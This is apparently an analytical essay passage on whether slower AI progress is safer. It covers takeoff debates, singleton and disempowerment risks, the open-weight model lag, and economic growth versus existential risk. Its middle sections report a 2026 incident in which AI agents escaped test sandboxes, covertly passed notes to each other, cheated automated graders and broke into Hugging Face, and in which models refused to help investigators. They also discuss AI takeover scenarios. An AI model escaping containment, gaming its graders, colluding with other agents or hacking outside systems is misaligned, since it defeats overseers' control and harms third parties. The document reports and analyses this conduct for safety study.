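At 30%, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but the information it provides is worth 0.63, so adopting is worthwhile. The information is worth much less if adoption can't be reversed. Even then, slightly pessimistic people should try AI in part of the economy, and slightly optimistic people should avoid using it everywhere.

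Gans's assumption works better for harms that depend on how people behave. No laboratory could have shown what happens to teenagers when all their friends use the same social network. Gans also gives the example of education, where AI may discourage students in the short run but offer them new ways to learn in the long run. For other harms, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, a laboratory test is the better way to learn. Gans was mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity. If the first clear sign of harm could be a catastrophe, the "can't reverse it" column applies, and d is far larger than 4.

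*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit them. Supporters of a gradual transition want something similar. This approach depends on keeping the experiments small, which one of the world's leading laboratories failed to do in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards. AI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

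OpenAI had two months of warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal service in mid-May. By 26 May some of them had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, they found that agents had taken control of it. They spent two days on repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Within two days, agents had found a new way to pass notes and a new route to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's main systems.

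OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 active at its height quickly joined in.

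The early failures resembled the large one very closely. In both May and July, the agents used the same internal service to get around an obstacle to their task. The people who saw the signs didn't connect them. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

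The first remedy failed almost immediately because OpenAI's staff had closed particular security holes without changing the models' tendency to look for them. The model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an essay in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating. When a grader misses a cheat, it gives full marks, which makes cheating more likely next time. Small failures that nobody notices are therefore wasted as warnings, and they can also train the AI to fail in bigger ways.

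Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own models until 20 July, after a separate alarm about its systems. It already had an AI system for reviewing what agents do in its products. When staff later ran that system on records of the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions, so using it in OpenAI's tests could have shortened the response considerably. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AI models refused to analyse the attack when Hugging Face's security team asked them to help investigate.

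The incident also complicates the choice between learning about AI in a laboratory and from its use. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so slower adoption by customers would not have prevented the attack.

### What institutions did about it

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and called it a "warning shot". The table counts from that date.

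| Response | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops training and running the model | 4 |
| State attorneys general write to OpenAI | 14 |
| Alabama announces a subpoena | 34 |
| The outside researchers publish their findings | 36 |
| OpenAI adopts rules for disclosing incidents | 57 |
| California sues | 118 |

The company could stop the model within days because it didn't need anyone's permission. It later blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring to cover all such work. Not every change increased safety. According to an August entry in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups.

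The outside investigation was quick and informative, but limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and their scope excluded the incidents in May and the company's own response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though the researchers wrote that they had disclosed any important removals.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Forlini reports that most of them happened in May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered some other cases on 25 May but did not publish them until 16 September, 16 weeks later. It therefore knew of several small failures almost seven weeks before the attack on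 Hugging Face, when the public did not.

Disclosure remains voluntary and has been incomplete. In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure and the 19 cases the public knew of may count different things, but the public still had a poor idea of how often this was happening.

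California's new law on frontier AI didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but according to KQED, this covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running. That is a serious flaw if the point of reporting is to learn from small failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm, which would include near misses. Wiener still thinks the law is strong, though he says the work isn't finished.

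The state's lawyers used older laws instead. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes a case based on unfair business practices and public nuisance, in which the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. General laws like these let a government act without waiting two years for a new one. But filing a lawsuit does not itself provide a remedy, and at the recent pace, AI capability would have nearly doubled between the announcement and the filing.

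Other developers also had warnings. In April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message back, KQED reports. The model did so and also built itself a route to the wider internet. In July Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

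By September, the warnings had changed what industry leaders were saying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown to give time to understand the new risks. AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft backed him. OpenAI said that alignment and monitoring weren't good enough for the industry to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Major developers also signed a White House-organised agreement on responsible development, but NPR notes that it is nonbinding, and each company still faces competition.

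That same month, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They wrote that the world had a "limited window", perhaps only months, to strengthen its defences. In California, a law took effect 23 months after Wiener's first bill, and it didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face.

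## Dangers that gradual change leaves or makes worse

If AI had improved more slowly, California might have had a law covering the attack on Hugging Face before it happened. Extra time helps less against a danger that nobody can locate in advance. It can also do harm if competitors use it to catch up or if dangerous tools keep getting cheaper.

### Thresholds on a smooth path

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago. Human brains have since tripled in size, although no generation differed much from its parents. Chimpanzees had no way to respond while this was happening, and they now survive only where people let them.

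In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this history to argue against the idea that gradual progress gives people time to adapt. They imagine an AI that needs a large share of the world's computers, so there seems to be no overhang. It might still be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people. They think there is plenty of room for such gains because a person runs on about 100 watts, while a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. That comparison shows that far more efficient minds are possible, but not how quickly an AI could work out how to build one.

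A smooth rise in ability can also cause an abrupt change in who wins. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

Suppose AIs and people compete in 101 separate contests, over things like markets, elections and computer networks, and whichever side wins most of them ends up in control.

| AI's rating lead | Chance of winning one contest | Chance of winning most of the 101 |
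|---|---|---|
| −100 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 35 | 55% | 84% |
| 100 | 64% | 99.8% |

As the AI gains those 200 points, it goes from moderately worse than people at each contest to moderately better, while its overall prospects go from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory. This would take four years if its rating rose 50 points a year, and eight years at half that pace. Real contests aren't independent, and the overall change would be less abrupt if the same stroke of luck decided many of them. Still, the extra four years would mainly help people who knew how close the ratings were, and nobody has such ratings for humanity and AI.

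Christiano answered the argument from evolution in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that were good at technology, science or passing on knowledge, because these skills made little difference to their survival. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills may never have spread. Once the skills began to matter, selection favoured them and human ability rose quickly. AI companies, however, want useful systems at every stage, so they should find the simple, powerful improvements early and progress should be smoother.

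One reader pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann was far better at making technology than other people, though his brain was about the same size. Christiano replied that his answer also applies to differences between people, but less well, because evolution came closer to selecting for technological skill in humans than in chimps.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that chimps have good memories and social skills but lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words, have nothing like an early language. The post also questions whether AI developers will pursue every simple but powerful change. If they overlook one, AI could improve suddenly for much the same reason that humans did.

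*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the human jump to the removal of a single bottleneck. Animals could pass very little of what they learned to the next generation, and progress became vastly faster once humans could pass on more through culture. On that view, the jump isn't evidence that intelligence generally tends to rise sharply. AI models have already absorbed much of human culture by training on people's writing, so they can't gain from it in the same way again. They might still gain from better ways of passing on what they learn themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this on a small scale when they left notes and files for each other.

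These replies are reasons to think a sudden jump in AI ability is less likely. They are weaker responses to the worry about thresholds, because the AI in the table takes control without any jump in ability.

### Many competitors or one winner

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks a fast transition is more likely to produce a singleton, a single power that no rival can challenge, because the leader can finish before anyone catches up. A slow transition may allow better control of AI, but it is more likely to leave several powers in competition, which he considers bad.

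Competition is dangerous because safety work takes time. A developer that is three months ahead can spend three months on extra tests and still be first. If five developers are within two weeks of each other, one that spends three months on extra tests will probably finish last.

A reader of Christiano's essay described a related problem. In a fast transition, the first AI that shares human aims only has to stop people from building a dangerous one. In a slow transition, several superhuman AIs may exist at once, and some of them probably won't share human aims. Those that do would have to compete under restrictions that the others ignore. Christiano agreed that neither case is strictly easier, because some safety plans work only if the transition is slow and others only if it is fast.

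The number of developers also matters. If each of n developers has a chance q of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the transition lasts T years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>nT</sup>

A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 5% chance of causing one in five years. The chance that at least one of ten such developers does so is almost 40%, compared with just under 10% if the transition lasts only one year. These figures treat the danger as a state risk, which accumulates with time. If developers learned from experience and the yearly chance halved each year, the five-year figure for ten developers would be 18%. If the danger instead came from each new generation of AI, however long the generation lasted, spreading the same generations over more years would not increase the risk.

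A singleton would end the race, but the outcome would then depend on who or what it was. If a dictator or an AI with inhuman aims won, no rival would be left to correct its mistakes. A fast transition doesn't avoid the race either, because the prospect of becoming a singleton gives developers a strong reason to cut corners beforehand, as Sandberg noted in 2010. Spare hardware makes a single winner more likely, but Bostrom also expects it to give small projects a better chance, and he thinks they are less likely to be careful. The winner could therefore be less trustworthy.

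### Whether a small lead could be decisive

A slow transition might still produce a single winner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world.

Kokotajlo argued from military history that, several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years, or even four months, might be as decisive as a 30-year lead would have been then. Technology companies often have leads of that size.

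He also thought an AI company could keep its discoveries secret for long enough. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but a whole economy is much harder to keep secret than one company's research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. If research became ten times faster, spying and leaking probably would not speed up as much.

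Within months, Kokotajlo found a serious flaw in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"). He had confused leads measured in ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival learns 100 ideas a year. The company is a year ahead. If AI then speeds up public research so that both learn 1,000 ideas a year, the rival will reach the company's present position in about five weeks. The company's lead in time has shrunk by nine tenths, even though it is still 100 ideas ahead.

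To stay a year ahead, the leading project would need 1,000 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of general progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead through a slow transition. Doing so would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead, like the first of two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart.

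One reader asked whether the power to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo said it might. On that view, speeding up public research would not by itself weaken the leader. But a three-year lead at the old pace would be only a tenth of the thirty-year lead he thought decisive, so the leader would have to get much further ahead.

Kokotajlo still thought one company could gain a decisive lead if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. It wouldn't have to fight a war, since it might take over a government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. On the corrected argument, a decisive lead is therefore less likely when research is widely shared, but still plausible when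 a few organisations do much of the work in secret.

### Losing influence without a crisis

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could lose control even if no project ever seized power. AI makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, and what they can measure is often a proxy for what they want. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. The police can cut reported crime from 500 to 400 by preventing a fifth of all crimes, or by discouraging victims from reporting crimes, so that only 40% are reported. An AI that aims to lower the number may find the second way easier.

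At first people would notice such tricks and choose better measures. As AI took over more decisions, the world would become too complicated for people to check, and they would need AI to design the new measures and judge whether those worked. Companies might increase profits by manipulating customers, and politicians might use AI to persuade voters that problems had gone away. Eventually, millions of AI systems, each pursuing an easily measured goal, would resist attempts at reform. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when most people agreed that something had gone badly wrong.

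Christiano's essay also describes a version in which years of gradual change lead to an abrupt loss of control. Some AIs might come to seek influence and behave well because that helps them gain it. Society would grow so dependent on them that it could no longer recover if many failed together. A war or a large cyberattack could then give them a reason to stop cooperating. In his review, Kokotajlo called a version of this the most plausible disaster he could imagine at the time and compared it to a coup by AI systems.

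Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even without AIs that seek power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI gets better and cheaper, competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with it, and they then have less reason to look after people's interests. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and the news, which weakens voters' ability to protect the influence they still have. In the end, people may be unable to reverse the change.

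This could happen without anyone becoming much poorer. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income, 60 in wages and 40 in profits. If the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, it collects 26 units, 69% of it from workers. AI then makes the economy ten times bigger while wages fall to 50. At the same tax rates, the government collects 205 units, only 7% of it from workers. Wages have fallen by a sixth, while the government's dependence on workers for revenue has fallen by about nine tenths. Governments that rely on oil revenue are in a similar position, and many of them answer to their citizens less than governments that rely on taxes.

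The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people who become unnecessary will also become powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and have legal rights. People whose AIs reliably did what they wanted could also ask for warnings about lost influence and advice on keeping it, and many would presumably act on that advice.

But competition could stop them. A company that keeps its human managers after its rivals have replaced theirs may go bankrupt, even if its owners understand the problem. Good advice is also less useful to people who own no AI systems or shares. And pensioners depend on other people to staff and fund the courts and governments that protect their rights, so their situation may not show what would happen if almost everyone stopped working.

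In *AI #197* (December 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people in AI had recently said they opposed handing the future over to it, and that many also recognised that strong forces would push towards a handover anyway. He objected that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". A slow transition would give people more time to make a plan while governments still depended on them. But without a crisis, people may not feel any need to make one, and dependence on AI can grow in the meantime.

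### Dangerous models in many hands

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, copy it or remove its safeguards. Closed models run only on computers that the developer controls or approves, so the developer can cut off a user who misuses one.

Open models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier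 with private models, so these figures probably understate the lead of closed models.

Other estimates of the general lag are slightly longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months in May 2026, compared with about three in October 2025.

For breaking into computers, the lag seems to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's index of such abilities in October 2026. A British government institute had found a gap of 4 to 7 months that July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

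Mozilla also finds that open models double the length of tasks they can do every 3.9 months, and closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, since Epoch AI's estimates of open models' general lag rose slightly between 2025 and 2026.

How the lag between closed and open models affects safety depends on the pace of progress. With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and doubling time of 5.5 months, closed models can do tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If closed models progressed half as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, that factor would fall to 1.32, so people with open models would be closer to the best available. If open models also slowed by half, the factor would stay at 1.74 and defenders would have 8.8 months to prepare instead of 4.4.

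A few months of early access can help defenders a lot. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected security teams early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The teams found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had similarly strong abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Barry also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model at cyber tasks.

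Software fixes can help attackers. Open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive the update, and attackers can use the fix to locate the weakness. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Even when defenders find a weakness first, attackers can exploit it before everyone's computers are updated.

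Hardware limits who can run the strongest open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier version of the leading open model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 AI chips to run it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A criminal with one computer is therefore much more than four months behind, unless he rents a bigger one.

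This limit weakens with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer chips matched the best models within a year. If each year chips become 49% more cost-effective and running a model of a given ability becomes four times as efficient, the hardware cost falls about sixfold. A model that needs $1 million of chips today would need less than $5,000 worth in three years.

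If a transition took one year, only large organisations might be able to run its most dangerous models before it ended. If it took ten, those models could reach small groups and individuals while societies were still adapting. Whether that makes a slow transition more dangerous depends on the kind of attack. Software companies can use the extra years to find and fix weaknesses, and open models can help them. A new disease is harder to defend against, because immune systems can't be updated remotely like software, and vaccines take time to make and distribute.

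### How each danger changes with pace

The table assumes that hardware keeps getting cheaper while AI progress slows down.

| Danger | As the pace slows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that also appear in weaker systems | Falls | Developers and governments have longer to find the cause and fix it |
| Crossing a threshold that nobody can locate | Stays about the same | Extra time helps mainly those who know how close the threshold is |
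| One project gaining power over everyone else | Falls | It has to stay ahead, and keep its discoveries secret, for longer |
| Developers cutting safety to keep up | Rises | More competitors stay close to the lead, and the race lasts longer |
| People losing influence as AI replaces them | Stays about the same | Voters have longer to protect themselves but less sense of urgency |
| Misuse that defenders can block | Falls | They have longer to repair weaknesses |
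| Misuse without a good defence | Rises | More people can afford to run dangerous models before the transition ends |

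## Whether slower economic growth makes the future safer

The pace of AI progress depends partly on the economy that pays for it. A richer world can afford more chips, researchers and bigger experiments, so anyone who wants AI to come slowly has some reason to hope for weak growth. But weak growth leaves less money for vaccines and safety research, and the world stays exposed to nuclear weapons and engineered diseases for longer.

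### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, raised the question on the forum LessWrong. FAI stands for "Friendly AI", meaning a highly capable AI whose aims are good for people. He had grown up thinking of growth as a huge part of human welfare, and he still thought that would be right if the world were going to carry on with steady progress. He didn't expect it to, for four reasons:

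1. The future depends mainly on whether people build a safe AI or an unsafe one first.
2. Safe AI needs more insights that come in sequence, such as a theory of how an AI can improve itself without changing its aims. Developers can more easily put together an unsafe AI from many separate pieces.
3. Unsafe AI probably gains more from raw computing power.
4. Economic growth brings more resources to both kinds of work.

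Suppose a safe AI needs ten insights, each of which takes a year and builds on the one before. An unsafe AI needs 100 components, each of which takes one engineer a year. If ten engineers work on the unsafe AI, both projects take ten years. If a richer economy doubles the staff of both, the unsafe AI takes five years, but the safe one still takes ten.

Yudkowsky therefore preferred a world where unsafe AI would arrive by default in 2055 to one where it would arrive in 2035. He expected people to object that growth would also produce more donors and geniuses for safety research, and replied that it would produce them for unsafe AI too. He asked whether a well-meaning person should help growth along when the chance arises, and was hesitant to promote his own ideas for increasing it, which included a network of robotic electric cars. He didn't propose slowing the economy on purpose, since the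 effect would be very small and many ways of doing it are risky.

### The deadline and the amount of safety work

In the discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai put numbers on a simpler version that doesn't need the premise about sequence. Unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work, and people do 10 units a year. Safe AI takes 2,000 units, and people do only 1 a year. If the economy never grows, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow 5% a year with the economy, the deadline T comes when

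10 × (e<sup>0.05T</sup> − 1) / 0.05 = 1,000

This gives about 36 years (Wei Dai said about 35). Growth has removed almost two thirds of the time.

Faster growth doesn't reduce the amount of safety work done, however. For every 10 units of work on unsafe AI, people do 1 unit on safe AI, whatever the growth rate. When the unsafe project reaches 1,000 units, the safe one has reached 100, or 5% of what it needs. The stagnant world does those 100 units over a century and the growing world does them in 36 years, but both are equally far from finishing safe AI.

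Slower growth therefore helps only if something improves with time rather than with economic growth. Wei Dai wanted time for "something to happen" that would change the ratio. Yudkowsky suggested that the change might come from the effective altruism movement, which was growing faster than the economy and included many people worried about AI. The table shows how much difference that could make.

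| Growth of the economy and unsafe AI work | Growth of safety work | Deadline | Safety work done by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 years | 100 units |
| 5% | 5% | 36 years | 100 units |
| None | 10% | 100 years | All 2,000 units, by year 53 |
| 5% | 10% | 36 years | 350 units |
| 5% | 15% | 36 years | About 1,430 units |

If safety work grows 10% a year for reasons unrelated to economic growth, the stagnant world finishes a safe AI with 47 years to spare. The growing world doesn't finish in time even if its economic growth raises that rate by 5 percentage points, as in the last row.

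Economic growth could also increase the amount of safety work done before the deadline. A commenter, owencb, thought richer societies would put a larger share of their resources into work without quick benefits, including AI safety. If safety work grew 8% a year in an economy growing at 5%, but didn't grow in a stagnant economy, people in the growing economy would do about 207 units by the deadline, twice as many as in the stagnant one. The result depends on how strongly each kind of work responds to growth, and owencb admitted to not having worked out all the implications.

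### Growth in the economy and growth in AI

Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other premises but thought growth would have the opposite effect. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. Robotic cars, and even small improvements like better coffee cup lids, give a researcher more time to think. One person can then do in sequence work that would otherwise have needed two, without handing it over to a successor who has to learn the subject first. Growth would therefore make research less parallel, which should favour safety.

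Her reply holds if growth makes researchers more productive, but not if it mostly adds more researchers. The rapid hiring at the leading AI laboratories is the kind of growth Yudkowsky feared, but little of it comes from growth in the world economy.

Another commenter, Kawoomba, had pointed out that economic growth and AI research are only loosely connected. Research is such a small part of the economy that almost anything else can have a bigger effect on growth. A cold war between China and the United States would slow economic growth while speeding up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed. Since then, training compute has grown rapidly through a pandemic, a burst of inflation and years of ordinary economic growth. The difference between 2% and 3% growth is therefore a poor guide to when dangerous AI will arrive, and the cause of a slowdown matters more than its size. A recession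 that ruined AI investors would delay AI, but one caused by preparations for war might bring it forward.

### How many premises have to hold

Christiano replied that the argument needs too many things to be true at once, and he listed five. The type of AI has to be the main thing that determines future welfare. AI has to arrive quite soon, with the relevant work already under way. A theory of stable goals has to be what separates safe AI from unsafe AI, and the need for sequential insights has to be the main difficulty in finding it. A small boost to this year's economy has to make AI research noticeably more parallel. He gave each condition at most a 50% chance and all five together less than 1%. Even if all five were true, he guessed that a year with 1% higher productivity would make the future only about 0.002% worse.

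Yudkowsky thought this method could make anything look unlikely. Someone writing before the moon landing could have listed many supposedly necessary steps, several of which would have proved unnecessary. He dismissed the premise about timing as irrelevant and merged the premises about theory and sequence into one. He gave odds of 5 to 1 to 10 to 1 in favor of the first premise, 2 to 1 to 4 to 1 in favor of the merged one, and at least 10 to 1 in favor of the last. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives between 51% and 66%. The two men's estimates therefore differed by a factor of at least 50 on nearly the same list, so listing the premises did little to settle the matter. Much of the gap came from their older disagreement about whether one AI would suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world.

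Christiano also objected, independently of the list, that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including education, science and better government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. He argued that if people reach a given level of technology sooner, fewer wars will have happened on the way, and those who have to decide whether to switch on a dangerous AI will be under less pressure. Yudkowsky answered that they would also have had fewer years to think about it. He suggested asking whether the world would be better prepared if it had reached the technology of 2013 in 2003.

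Neither Yudkowsky nor Wei Dai could show that the effect he described was larger. Yudkowsky said the debate had made him doubt his conclusion but not reject it, and Wei Dai also became less certain.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accumulate over time, from step risks, which come with making a transition once, however long people wait beforehand. Christiano's point about wars concerns a state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war between rival powers. Switching on the first superhuman AI might carry a step risk. Delay adds to state risk, but it can reduce step risk if people use the time to prepare.

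Suppose the present world has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, and a successful transition to advanced AI would end that danger. Waiting 100 years costs 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%, and waiting 50 years costs about 4.9%. If the transition itself carries a 10% risk after a century of preparation, the overall chance of survival is 0.905 × 0.9, or 81.4%. Halving the wait gives better odds only if

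0.951 × (1 − s) > 0.814

where s is the step risk after 50 years of preparation. This requires s to be below about 14.4%. If the lost 50 years would have reduced the step risk from 20% to 10%, hurrying is a mistake. If they would have reduced it from 12% to 10%, hurrying is safer.

| State risk per year | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 50 years | Step risk below which halving the wait pays |
|---|---|---|---|
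| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| 1% | 63.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |

The figure of 0.1% a year comes from the economist Nicholas Stern, and nobody has a reliable way to check it. The economist Philip Trammell has used 1% a century as an illustration, which is about the rate in the first row of the table. At that lower rate, hurrying is safer only if 50 years of preparation would reduce the step risk by less than half a percentage point. People who disagree about speed may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the world already is.

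Almost all of the state risk comes from people. The historical record suggests that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year, or about 0.01% in a century.

### Whether wealth makes people careful

In 2019 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, used economic theory to argue in a first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that faster growth might be safer in the long run. The published version, *Existential risk and growth* (2020), concluded that risk probably rises and then falls as the world gets richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. Poor countries accept dirty air in exchange for factories, and rich ones pay to clean it up. Works in Progress' *securing posterity* explains that people now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths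 than they did a century ago, because they are richer and so value life more.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the argument in stages. The simplest version has only state risk, which depends on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is

S = e<sup>−X</sup>

where X adds up, over every level of technology, the yearly risk at that level multiplied by the years spent there. Suppose the world has to spend 50 years at a level with a 0.1% yearly risk and 50 years at a level with a 0.3% risk, after which it is safe. X is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, X falls to 0.1 and survival rises to 90%. People in the faster world would see the danger rise 25 years earlier and might conclude that speed was a mistake, although it had improved their chances.

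Stopping at the first level would be worse than either. The yearly risk would stay at 0.1% forever, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if that happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

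This version assumes that advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary burst of growth can't change that. The second stage gives a reason to hope. Society can consume everything it is able to produce, A, or give up part of it for safety. If x is the share it consumes, consumption and yearly risk are

C = A·x

δ = k·A<sup>α</sup>·x<sup>β</sup>

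where k is a constant. In their example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, but halving x cuts it to a quarter. When technology doubles, society can keep consumption where it was, spend all the gains on safety and end up with half the risk.

Whether slower growth makes the future safer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Economists measure this with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2<sup>γ</sup>. If γ is above 1, a society that makes the best choices spends nothing on safety at first, then devotes a growing share of its income to it, and has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, people continue to value extra consumption too highly, and a catastrophe eventually happens. Common estimates are between 1 and 2, and the example uses 1.5.

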